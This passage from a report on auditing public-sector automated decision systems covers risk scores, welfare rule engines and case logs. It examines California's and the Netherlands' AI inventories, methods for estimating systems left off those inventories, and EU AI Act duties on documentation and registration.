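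The screen also makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, found that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection. A high acceptance rate would therefore be hard to interpret, because officials may sometimes accept a recommendation to avoid typing an explanation rather than because they agree with it. Solicitors quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons, and that the Home Office uses the tool in decisions about people in immigration detention. The Home Office maintains that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant bail or order removal. Both statements could be true if the tool only brings forward a case and someone then makes that decision. Tracing a few detention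 cases would help to settle this, but the ICO's ruling does not, because it was about what the Home Office had to disclose.

### Mapping the Avola tool with people outside the office

Public bodies often answer the fourth question by saying that a person decides. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a chapter on automated decisions in Dutch administrative law, cites a 2018 survey in which many authorities said that their software might detect a problem or offer advice, but that a civil servant always reviewed the result before any decision.

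Such an assurance also appears in a Dutch city's public register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers judge whether people qualify for welfare benefits. According to the entry, the caseworker has the final say. Avola is a rule engine that applies a coded version of the benefits law, and it contains no machine learning. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of the surrounding decision system people could work out from the register. Its eight participants were four municipal employees, two staff members of a municipal ombudsman and two people from civil society organisations.

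Six of the eight took part in mapping workshops. The researchers gave them a large printed map of what the register disclosed, with a few additions from other public documents, and asked them to mark what was missing. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the tool. The civil society participants added ways to complain and asked whether the risk assessments covered the version of Avola now in use. The ombudsman's staff added least, because they cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

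The researchers then applied a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal, and draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The analyst then looks for actions, or failures to act, that could lead to a loss, and builds a scenario around each one. In the scenario closest to the benefits office, Avola receives out-of-date personal data and recommends a refusal. Because the caseworker thinks of Avola as software that merely applies the law, they see no reason to doubt the result and approve it.

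The register does not describe the conditions that determine whether the caseworker really has the final say. A civil society participant suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation to quality-control staff. If so, Avola creates the same lopsided incentive as IPIC. The citizen's complaint would then go to the caseworker responsible for the case, who might have missed the error. The city's own assessment could not show how often this happens, because it gave no error rate and stated only that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

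The scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the city's assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. No caseworkers, developers or benefit claimants took part in the workshops, so nobody there could say from daily experience how often caseworkers overrule the tool. The city has not checked its claim that caseworkers have the final say, though the claim may be true.

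### Measuring how much a component changes

A trace shows whether a decision used an automated component and at which step. Measuring how much the component influences decisions requires comparing what people decide with it to what they would have decided without it. The rate at which people agree with the component can't measure this influence, as the two invented offices with 95 per cent agreement showed.

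The most direct comparison is a randomised trial. In an invented example, the office takes 400 claims that the scoring program has flagged as risky and randomly chooses 200 on which caseworkers will see the flag. Caseworkers refuse 60 of the 200 claims with a visible flag and 36 of the 200 with a hidden one.

Weight = 30% − 18% = 12 percentage points

Standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 4.2 points

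95% interval = 12 ± 1.96 × 4.2 ≈ 4 to 20 points

The visible flag therefore led to about 24 extra refusals among 200 claims, though the true effect could plausibly be a third of that or much larger. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many claims. The formula also treats each claim as independent evidence. If three strict caseworkers got most of the files with a visible flag, their strictness might explain the difference, so each caseworker should receive files with and without a visible flag.

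Twelve points is an average, so it can hide changes in opposite directions. A flag that produced 30 new refusals and prevented six would give the same result as one that produced 24 and prevented none. The figure also doesn't show whether the flag improves decisions. The extra 24 people refused may have been ineligible, or caseworkers may have lost patience with them. To find out, someone who doesn't know which claims showed a flag would have to redo a sample from both groups.

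The trial also measures only the effect of showing the flag, not the effect of selecting a claim for review. Suppose caseworkers refuse 8 per cent of randomly drawn claims when they see no flag, again an invented figure. The gap between 8 and 18 per cent then reflects the program's choice of claims, and the gap between 18 and 30 per cent reflects the flag's effect on the caseworker. But if the office pays unselected claims without review, selection alone raises a flagged claimant's chance of refusal at this step from zero to 18 per cent.

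The Dutch benefits service did not separate these effects. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* compares 1,200 files from the model with 1,200 from other checks and finds no sign that officials treated the model's files more harshly. Officials even telephoned the applicant or a third party more often for the model's files, in 140 files against 83. However, the researchers drew a fixed number of files for each outcome, such as 100 stopped childcare claims from each group. This made the share of stopped claims equal by design, so the study could not show whether selection by the model made a stop more likely. It also could not show the effect of a high-risk label, because the comparison files carried one too, from another source. The rent comparison group turned out to be unsuitable, and the childcare one came from a process that used data prepared for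 the model.

A trial in a working office also has practical problems. Caseworkers who know about it may behave differently, and they may guess which claims have had a flag removed. Removing some components takes a lot of staff time. To test the summaries, one group of caseworkers would have to read all forty pages, and at half an hour a file, 200 files would take 100 hours. The office also can't hide a queueing rule from the claimants whose cases it delays.

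A lottery is ethically difficult because it changes people's chances of getting money they may need for rent. If the flag is misleading, the trial causes wrongful refusals in one group. If it is accurate, hiding it means paying some claims that the office should have refused, and in a police station the missing warning could put someone in danger. An office that already has good reason to think a flag discriminates, as the Dutch nationality indicator did, should switch it off instead of running a trial to measure the damage.

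Using copies of closed claims avoids most of the harm because no payment depends on the result, but caseworkers may be more or less careful for the same reason. Alternatively, the caseworker can record a provisional decision on a live claim, then see the flag and have the chance to change the decision. This shows which individual decisions the flag changed, which the lottery cannot. It probably understates the flag's weight, because people are reluctant to change an answer they have just written down.

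## How to list an organisation's AI systems and estimate what is missing

The benefits office is one part of a city government that also collects taxes, inspects restaurants and hires staff. Tracing even one kind of decision takes days, so someone has to choose which to trace first. An inventory, a list of the automated systems an organisation uses, can guide that choice. Organisations that publish their inventory usually call it a register.

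An incomplete inventory can mislead, because a supervisor can't tell from the list what is missing. In 2024, nearly 200 Californian state bodies reported that they used no high-risk systems. One of them was the state's prison service, which had been scoring prisoners with such a system for about a decade.

### Four places to look

Most inventories start with a survey in which a central team asks someone in each department to list the AI systems it uses. Surveys are cheap, and they can pick up tools that don't appear in purchasing records, such as a scoring program that an analyst wrote. But they find only the systems that the respondent knows about and recognises as AI. A chief information officer may not know what caseworkers do with the office's software, and a caseworker may not know all the software the office runs.

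Purchase records (contracts, invoices and card payments) don't depend on anyone's memory, but they miss systems that staff built themselves. In a Dutch count of 287 government systems in use or on trial, organisations had developed 115 entirely in-house. A contract also doesn't prove that anyone uses the product. Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told the news site CalMatters that even where a department has a contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

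Software and network records show what is installed, which features are switched on and which outside AI services the office's computers connect to. They could reveal a drafting assistant added by a word-processor update, or an official who pastes claims into a chatbot at work. They wouldn't show an official doing the same on a private phone, or whether the chatbot's answer affected a decision.

Interviews take longest but are the best way to learn how people use a tool. A product's name on an invoice doesn't show which of its features are in use. The California Science Center, a state museum, reported its video-surveillance software as a high-risk system. It then checked with its operations managers, who confirmed that the automated features were off and that they had no plans to use them.

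### Which components a definition lets in

The inventory's designers also have to decide what counts as a system, how risky a system must be to be listed, which bodies must report and what they may leave out. These choices can matter more than how careful the search is.

A 2023 Californian law covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". It applies only to those that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that helps or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects people. The law excludes spam filters, calculators, databases and several other everyday tools. The Dutch auditors who counted 287 systems used the EU's definition of AI, which they took to mean software that learns from data. They excluded simple rule-based systems and anything officials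 used on a personal account.

Applied to the hypothetical benefits office, the two definitions give different lists:

| Component | California's law | Dutch audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting rule with fixed, hand-written criteria | Probably not | No |
| Error score learned from past claims | Yes | Yes |
| Half-page summary by a language model | Unclear, since it is not a score, classification or recommendation | Yes |
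| Letter drafted after the official has decided | Probably not | Yes |
| The same letter, drafted on the official's private chatbot account | Probably not | No |

Neither definition reliably covers the sorting rule, even though that rule decides which claims get a careful reading. Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, and IPIC, the British immigration tool, also run on fixed rules, so an inventory of this kind might miss both. A supervisor who wants to know what affects decisions would do better to ask about any software that selects, scores, summarises or recommends, and to record separately whether it uses AI.

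### California's empty inventory

The 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces a discretionary decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect. The law's examples include decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

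For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology listed 204 agencies and emailed instructions to their information officers, with the legal definition of a high-risk system printed on the form. It sent weekly reminders before the deadline of 30 August 2024. According to its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system. The 97 per cent response rate measures only how many agencies returned the form, so it doesn't show that their answers were correct.

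Some of the answers seemed to conflict with public knowledge. The corrections department was using COMPAS, a commercial tool that assesses prisoners and that critics have accused of racial bias. CalMatters also pointed to the employment department, which had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 Christmas holidays after a Thomson Reuters tool gave applicants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. In 2025, the employment department declined to say whether it still used the tool, saying the information could help criminals.

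Porat said that it was up to each agency to interpret the law, and that the California Department of Technology relied on what agencies reported. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help with interpretation to their own lawyers. It also gives a clear example of a tool that an agency should report, in which AI recommends approving or denying benefits and staff rely on the recommendation.

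CalMatters also found that legislative staff had estimated that a proposed law on assessing similar algorithms would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which appears to contradict the claim that there were none to assess. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. The estimates are weaker evidence than COMPAS because they concerned a different bill and did not identify the systems.

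### What changed in the second inventory

The second inventory came out in June 2026, although the law sets an annual deadline of 1 January. The department surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because it now counted the California State University as one agency instead of 24. It received 175 answers and excused the other seven, most of which were already covered by another agency's answer. This time, four agencies reported high-risk systems, six of which were in use:

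| Agency | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections department | COMPAS | Assesses prisoners' needs and recommends rehabilitation programmes |
| Corrections department | California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Predicts the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Corrections department | Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
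| California State University | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| California State University | Turnitin's AI detector | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Employment department | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk |

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* also lists an image analyser for cannabis packaging, still in development, and a discontinued trial in which a language model screened job applications.

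The CSRA shows how serious an omission can be. It scores people from 1 to 5 using factors such as age, gender and criminal record. A score of 5 bars a prisoner from the state's community re-entry programmes and brings stricter supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The parole system also uses the CSRA score, so one wrong record can affect two of the six listed systems. Tracing a decision would reveal such links, which a count of systems leaves out.

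According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the technology department credits the longer list to a more thorough evaluation, which included meetings with agencies. Its follow-up questions were more specific than those on the first form. The department asked whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people, and in which areas of life. It also asked whether staff acted immediately on a simplified output or weighed a more complex one in a wider review.

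These questions probably improved the list, but they can't fully explain why six systems appeared. They explain much better why systems were removed. The department describes interviews only with agencies that had already reported a system. Ten agencies did so at first. The other 165 answered "none" and, as far as the department describes its checks, had no such interview. The department also let agencies add a system after the deadline, and the press coverage in 2025 may have made some of them reconsider.

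Six agencies withdrew seven systems, and the technology department agreed with each withdrawal. (KPBS counts six systems, but the transport department had reported two.) Most of the reasons are easy to accept. The transport department's tools supported general traffic research, another agency's tool protected computers from attack, and the museum had switched off the relevant features in its surveillance software. The finance department withdrew a tool for analysing draft legislation because it did not materially affect individuals.

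Two withdrawals are harder to judge from the brief reasons given. The rehabilitation department reported a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", then concluded that the law exempted it because it only compiled data. The state's health care access agency withdrew a funding portal, partly because it used no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. If the portal applies fixed eligibility rules, it could still refuse someone wrongly. Both agencies also said that their systems did not materially affect any individual. An interview with an applicant or caseworker might help to confirm this.

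The question about immediate decisions also needs care, because the law covers systems that only assist a decision. The employment department rightly reported its fraud tool, even though it described the tool's output as one of many factors.

### Bodies and tools outside California's list

Even with better questions, California would have missed some users of such tools, because the law excludes the University of California, the Legislature, the courts and most boards whose members the governor or Legislature appoints. CalMatters notes that the law also leaves out local governments and school districts, where police use AI and teachers grade papers with it. The article also says that Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, need not report, but the California Department of Technology lists it among the agencies that must.

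Some tools within state agencies are also missing. KPBS mentions trials of generative AI to help businesses file taxes and to support staff who work on homelessness, as well as the state university's contract for a version of ChatGPT. The state was about to introduce Poppy, an assistant for drafting documents and researching policy, across its departments. None of these is necessarily high-risk under the law, but a general assistant can become part of a decision if an official uses it to summarise a case. The technology department made a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI but refused to give it to CalMatters, citing security, so the public can't check whether it fills these gaps.

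### The Dutch survey and register

The Dutch count has a similar weakness but gives far more detail. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) chose 70 central government organisations for their effect on citizens and businesses and asked each to list its AI systems, including experiments from the past five years. All 70 responded, though three ministries answered together, and they reported 433 systems.

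Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 per cent, appeared in the government's public algorithm register. However, only 120 of the 433 were in use, while 167 were ongoing experiments and 141 had been ended. Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register would have covered only about 18 per cent of the systems in use. Leaving a system out didn't necessarily break a rule, because not every system in use had to be registered and the deadlines for publishing the more important ones had not yet passed.

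The figure of 433 is uncertain because the auditors did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. The police reported 23 systems in use and the employee insurance agency, UWV, reported 10, while 88 per cent of organisations reported three or fewer. The police and UWV may use much more AI than the others, or they may have searched more carefully. Some organisations told the auditors they were unsure whether they used any systems that EU law was about to ban.

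Organisations also assigned the risk levels themselves. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, they rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and left 42 unrated. EU law imposes strict duties on high-risk systems and no further duties on minimal-risk ones, so the Netherlands Court of Audit concludes that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category. The auditors did not test whether any organisation had acted on this incentive. Three organisations each put their fingerprint-matching tools in a different category, which could be legitimate because the category depends on what the organisation uses the tool for.

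Inexperience may explain as much as the incentive does. One organisation had provisionally rated all its relatively simple AI as minimal-risk and expected some of the ratings to change. For more than half of the 287 systems, organisations either had not assessed the risks or did not know whether anyone had. An inventory that includes only high-risk systems depends on judgements that many organisations have barely begun to make. Listing every system first and sorting by risk afterwards would be safer.

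The public register has grown since then. The junior interior minister told parliament in September 2025 that the register held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 at the start of the year (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). These figures cover every level of government, so dividing them by the auditors' 433 would be meaningless. The minister decided for the time being against a legal duty to register, but asked the government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness.

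Figures from individual ministries are more useful because they include what is still unpublished. In July 2025 the justice and asylum ministries had published in the register 3 of the 10 high-risk AI systems they knew about, and 11 of the 22 other algorithms with a significant impact (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). The published share of all their high-risk systems may be lower, because they may have had some they did not know about. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator still rated progress on registration as insufficient. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) attributes the gap to there being almost no duty to register, and calls for one soon.

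Britain's register has grown too, from 59 records in May 2025 to 125 in April 2026. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. Without a count of the tools that should have a record, nobody can tell whether departments are catching up or adding new tools as fast as they publish records of old ones.

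### Why systems go missing

In 2018, New York City set up a task force to recommend how the city should manage automated decision systems. Its members disagreed about what counted as one, and the task force published its report in November 2019 without ever receiving a full list of the systems the city used. If the city was unwilling to provide this information, a longer questionnaire would not have helped.

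Systems go missing for several reasons, and a better survey removes only some of them:

| Cause | Example | Would a better survey help? |
|---|---|---|
| The body doesn't have to answer | California's courts and school districts | No, the law or mandate has to change |
| The definition leaves the tool out | A fixed rule that sorts claims | Yes, if the survey can ask more widely than the definition |
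| The respondent misjudges the risk | COMPAS in California's first inventory, perhaps | Yes, with factual questions and someone else to classify the answers |
| The respondent doesn't know about the tool | AI that arrives in a software update | Only a little; software records and tracing work better |
| The respondent prefers not to report it | A system that would face strict duties if rated high-risk | Not much; someone independent has to check |
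| The answer is missing or out of date | Six Californian agencies in 2024 | Yes, with reminders and regular updates |

The third cause is probably the easiest to fix. To answer "Do you use a high-risk automated decision system?", respondents have to reach a legal conclusion. A central team could instead ask which programs give staff a score, flag, ranking, summary or draft about a person, and what staff do next. The team could then apply the legal definition consistently to the answers. It would receive many trivial entries, but it could discard those more easily than it could find a system that nobody had reported.

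The central team should also interview some of the departments that answered "none". Suppose 160 departments answer "none" and the team interviews 20 of them, chosen at random. If it finds an unreported system in four, about 32 of the 160 probably have one. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from about 13 to 66 departments, but it would show that "none" is not a reliable answer.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

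An organisation can also estimate how much is missing by searching twice in different ways and comparing the lists. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

In an invented example, a survey finds 40 systems and purchase records find 30, with 12 on both lists. The survey therefore found 12 of the 30 systems in the purchase records, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all systems, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The general formula is

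estimated total = first list × second list / overlap = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different systems, so about 42 are on neither. Merging the lists would not show a manager that so many might be missing.

Because the overlap is so small, chance can change the estimate a lot. A standard small-sample version of the formula gives a total of about 97 systems, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 65 to 130, so the number of missing systems could be under ten or over seventy.

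Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the survey lists a "claims risk tool" and the invoice gives only the supplier's name, the team may count one system as two. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133. Both searches also need to cover the same departments and period and use the same definition of a system. Otherwise, a tool that the office stopped using before the survey will look like one that the survey missed.

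The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other, which is often false. A large fraud-detection contract is easy to find in the accounts, and everyone in the department has heard of it. A cheap add-on may be hidden in a software bundle and known to only two people. Both searches tend to find the same prominent systems, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low.

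The same three figures could come from an organisation with 150 systems, of which 50 are prominent and 100 obscure:

| Systems | Actual number | Found by survey | Found in purchase records | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| All | 150 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

Within each group, the two searches are independent. The survey finds 60 per cent of the prominent systems, so it should find 60 per cent of the 18 in the purchase records, or 10.8. It finds 10 per cent of the obscure systems, so it should find 1.2 of the 12 in the purchase records. The combined totals are again 40 systems in the survey, 30 in the purchase records and 12 in both, so the formula again gives 100. But the organisation has 150 systems, and 92 of them are on neither list.

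Estimating each group separately would correct this error if the team could tell the groups apart. But an overlap of about one obscure system is too small to support an estimate, and if the overlap were zero, the formula would give no answer.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems, 60 bought and 40 built in-house. Staff remember what they built, so the survey finds 30 of the 40 in-house systems but only 20 of the 60 bought ones. Purchase records list 30 of the bought systems and none of the in-house ones. The expected overlap is 10, so the formula gives 50 × 30 / 10 = 150, which is 50 too many. The team should therefore use this pair of lists to estimate only the bought systems, which gives 20 × 30 / 10 = 60, and look for the in-house ones another way, such as by checking records of the programs running on the organisation's servers.

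The team could check the first estimate of 100 with a third search that doesn't depend on how well known a system is. It could trace a random selection of decisions and count how many of the systems it finds are on the merged list of 58. If it finds 25 systems and only 10 are on the list, the estimated total is 58 × 25 / 10 = 145, much closer to the true 150. This estimate may still be low, because randomly selected decisions are more likely to involve systems that handle many cases, and more people probably know about those systems.

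## What to record about each component, including bought-in tools and agents

When a claimant asks why the office refused their claim in March, the benefits manager needs to know what the claims summary tool is for, whether it had changed by March, and what it produced for that claim. An inventory entry such as "claims summary tool, in use" won't help. The three facts belong in separate records, because different people hold them and they go out of date at different rates.

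| Record | Question it answers | Who usually has the facts | When it needs a new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description | What is the component for, who supplies it, and at which step does it act? | The supplier and the team that introduced it | When its purpose or place changes |
| Change history | What is different from last month? | The supplier and anyone who can alter the settings | At every update or new setting |
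| Case log | What happened to this claim? | The office's own software | For every case |

A change history has to cover settings and instructions as well as software versions. If someone raises the threshold for a risk flag from 60 to 70, or rewords the instruction the office gives its language model, the version number stays the same but some claimants get different treatment. Each entry needs the date, the old and new setting or wording, the reason and the name of whoever made the change. The manager can then check whether a jump in refusals followed a recorded change.

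### The log of one refused claim

Suppose the office receives a forty-page claim for housing support on the morning of 3 March, and an official refuses it that afternoon. An invented case log for the claim might look like this:

| Component and version | Output | When the official saw it | What the official did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score 3.2 | 09:14: 71 out of 100, "high" | 14:02, before any document | Nothing recorded |
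| Sorting rule 7 | 09:14: slow queue, because the score was above 60 | Never | Nothing |
| Summary tool, version of 28 February | 09:15: half a page, with no mention of rent arrears | 14:02 | Kept it open for two minutes |
| Letter tool 1.9 | 09:16: draft refusal | 14:04 | Changed one word and signed at 14:07 |

Four more entries complete the log:

- Original documents: the official opened two of the forty pages, for 40 seconds in total.
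- Provisional view before seeing the score: none recorded.
- Override: none.
- Reason for the decision: "No evidence of arrears."

The office could truthfully write in its system description that the software assists officials, who make the final decision. But the log shows that a draft refusal was ready almost five hours before the official opened the file, that the official saw the score before any of the evidence, and that the reason for refusal concerns a subject missing from the summary. The refusal may still be right, since the claimant may have sent no evidence of arrears, but the manager now knows to look for it in the 38 unopened pages.

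Logs become more useful when the manager can search many of them at once. Suppose the old version of the summary tool handled 450 claims in February and the new version handled 450 in March. Officials refused 18 of the February claims and 41 of the March claims for lack of evidence of arrears. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 500 such comparisons. But March's claimants may have differed from February's, so the manager still has to reread the 41 files, which would take a few days.

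It is hard to record whether the official saw an output before forming a view, because software can record when a screen opened but not when someone made up their mind. For a sample of claims, the office could ask the official to type a one-line provisional view before the score appears. Reading time is a crude measure because a file can sit open while the official is on the telephone. If managers use the log to rank staff, officials may start leaving documents open to look thorough.

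The form should require a reason whether or not the official follows the software's recommendation. Otherwise it will create the same incentive to accept recommendations as the Home Office's immigration tool, which requires officials to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act covers parts of all three records. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider must write technical documentation that covers the system's purpose, design, testing, oversight measures and changes over its life. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, mainly so that regulators can inspect it. Under Article 13, the deployer instead receives instructions for use, which must explain the system's capabilities and limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

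Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. This is less than a full case log, because the general rule doesn't require a record of whether an official read the summary or disagreed with the score. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified a match.

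The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An office that uses a supplier's online service may have no logs of its own, so it needs a contractual right to obtain the supplier's. Six months may also be too short. If the claimant's appeal against the March refusal reaches a hearing in November, the office could lawfully have deleted the log in September.

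Naming an overseer doesn't show that anyone oversees the system. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Its *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* instead lists a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom to alert, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An office could put most of this in the system description, but the record of abnormal behaviour has to come from logs.

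### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, apart from one provision on guidelines. For the uses in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, the timetable is now as follows:

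| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, logging and instructions for use | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping logs for at least six months | Whoever controls them | 2 December 2027 |
| Not using an unregistered high-risk system | Public-sector deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Registering systems, and public bodies' use of them | Provider and public-sector deployer | Formally 2 August 2026, but the register is not ready |

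The dates in the first four rows move to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Lawmakers gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

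The registration duty is in Section 5, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists it as formally applicable from 2 August 2026. But Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not set up the register until the second half of 2027. The amendment also postponed the section containing the rules that define a high-risk system. It is therefore unclear how anyone could comply with the duty or who would enforce it.

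The Act's duties for high-risk systems generally don't apply if a provider sells a system before the rules start and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so an unchanged scoring program that a council buys in 2029 could be exempt because another council bought the same one in 2027. Without a change history, neither council could tell whether an update had ended the exemption.

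The benefits office can start keeping a log before these dates. Data protection law already requires organisations to document how they process personal data and, for high-risk processing, to assess the effects on people.

### What the EU register will and won't show

A provider can avoid most of the duties for a system with a use listed in Annex III by concluding that the system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if, for example, the system only does preparatory work for a person's assessment and poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it probably doesn't cover the error score. The supplier of the summary tool might try to use it, and the missing rent arrears show why that would matter.

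In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers would no longer have to register systems they had exempted in this way. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would weaken accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The final law keeps the registration duty but no longer requires a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, or a list of the countries where it is available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires providers to state the system's purpose and the legal condition they rely on. Someone reading the register may therefore learn that the provider considers summarising a claim to be preparatory work, but not why. The provider must still write down its full assessment, which regulators can request. The benefits manager has no such right, so the office should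 ask for a copy in its contract.

Even a complete register would include little about where a system's output enters a decision or how much weight it carries. For a high-risk system, the provider describes the system's purpose, inputs and basic logic. A public body that uses it adds its own contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its impact assessments. There is no field for the version in use, when officials see the output or how often they reject it.

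The register also leaves out many uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, private deployers don't have to register their use, and entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, on the trial site, therefore overstates the database's coverage when it claims to offer a "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

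### British transparency records and Canadian impact assessments

Britain's transparency records include more about the step at which a tool acts. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), illustrates the form with a fictional council that allocates about 3,000 school places a year. One model estimates each child's travel time to school, and a rule-based model, version 4.1, uses those estimates to allocate the places. Staff then "sense check" the results and can override them. Each model has its own entry, so readers can see the travel-time model instead of just an "admissions tool".

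Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they put an automated decision system into use. It scores the answers and assigns one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. The two forms overlap, but they would help the benefits manager with different questions:

| What the manager wants to know | UK transparency record | Canadian impact assessment |
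|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Names the team, the role of the senior owner and the supplier | Asks whether records show who is authorised to decide |
| Where does the tool act? | Describes the decision process and what staff see | Asks whether the system assists or replaces a person's judgement |
| How serious could the harm be? | Describes risks and links to assessments | Calculates an impact level |
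| Has it changed? | Gives the model version and maintenance arrangements | Asks whether the department will log changes |
| What happened in one case? | Not covered, though it gives the yearly number of decisions | Asks whether records show the version behind each decision, and whether someone logs overrides |

The Canadian form has better questions about case logs, but a department can answer them with just "yes". Enough favourable answers about safeguards also reduce the impact score by 15 per cent. A supervisor should therefore ask to see the log for one real decision. The fictional British council says it collects figures on overrides and successful appeals, but its sample record doesn't include them. Neither the Canadian nor the British form measures how much a tool influences decisions.

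British guidance helps in deciding which software to record. It would probably exclude software that transcribes handwriting for an archive, but might include the same software if it reads paper application forms. An applicant with unusual handwriting could lose out before any official sees the form.

### What Dutch auditors found in nine government algorithms

Organisations often lack the facts that these forms ask for. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, tested nine algorithms against basic requirements, and three met them all. The auditors chose algorithms partly because their use carried risks, so these figures don't give a failure rate for the whole government.

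In two of the failures, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms to suppliers without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, so it might not have found out if the algorithm worked less well for people with darker skin, for example. It had not assessed the consequences for data protection either. The police were not checking their crime-forecasting system for bias.

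Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Access matters to a supervisor because an unknown person who can alter a threshold or a claimant's income can also make the change history wrong. The Dutch benefits service was one of the organisations with weak computer controls, and its data team had also given colleagues risk scores without recording the requests.

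Three systems met every requirement, so the standard was achievable. They matched traffic fines to number plates, checked benefit payments and decided whether people were medically fit to drive. The driving system shows that a system can be well controlled even when it makes consequential decisions partly automatically.

The auditors recommended written agreements with suppliers, continuous checks that suppliers keep to them, better access controls and regular tests for bias. They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

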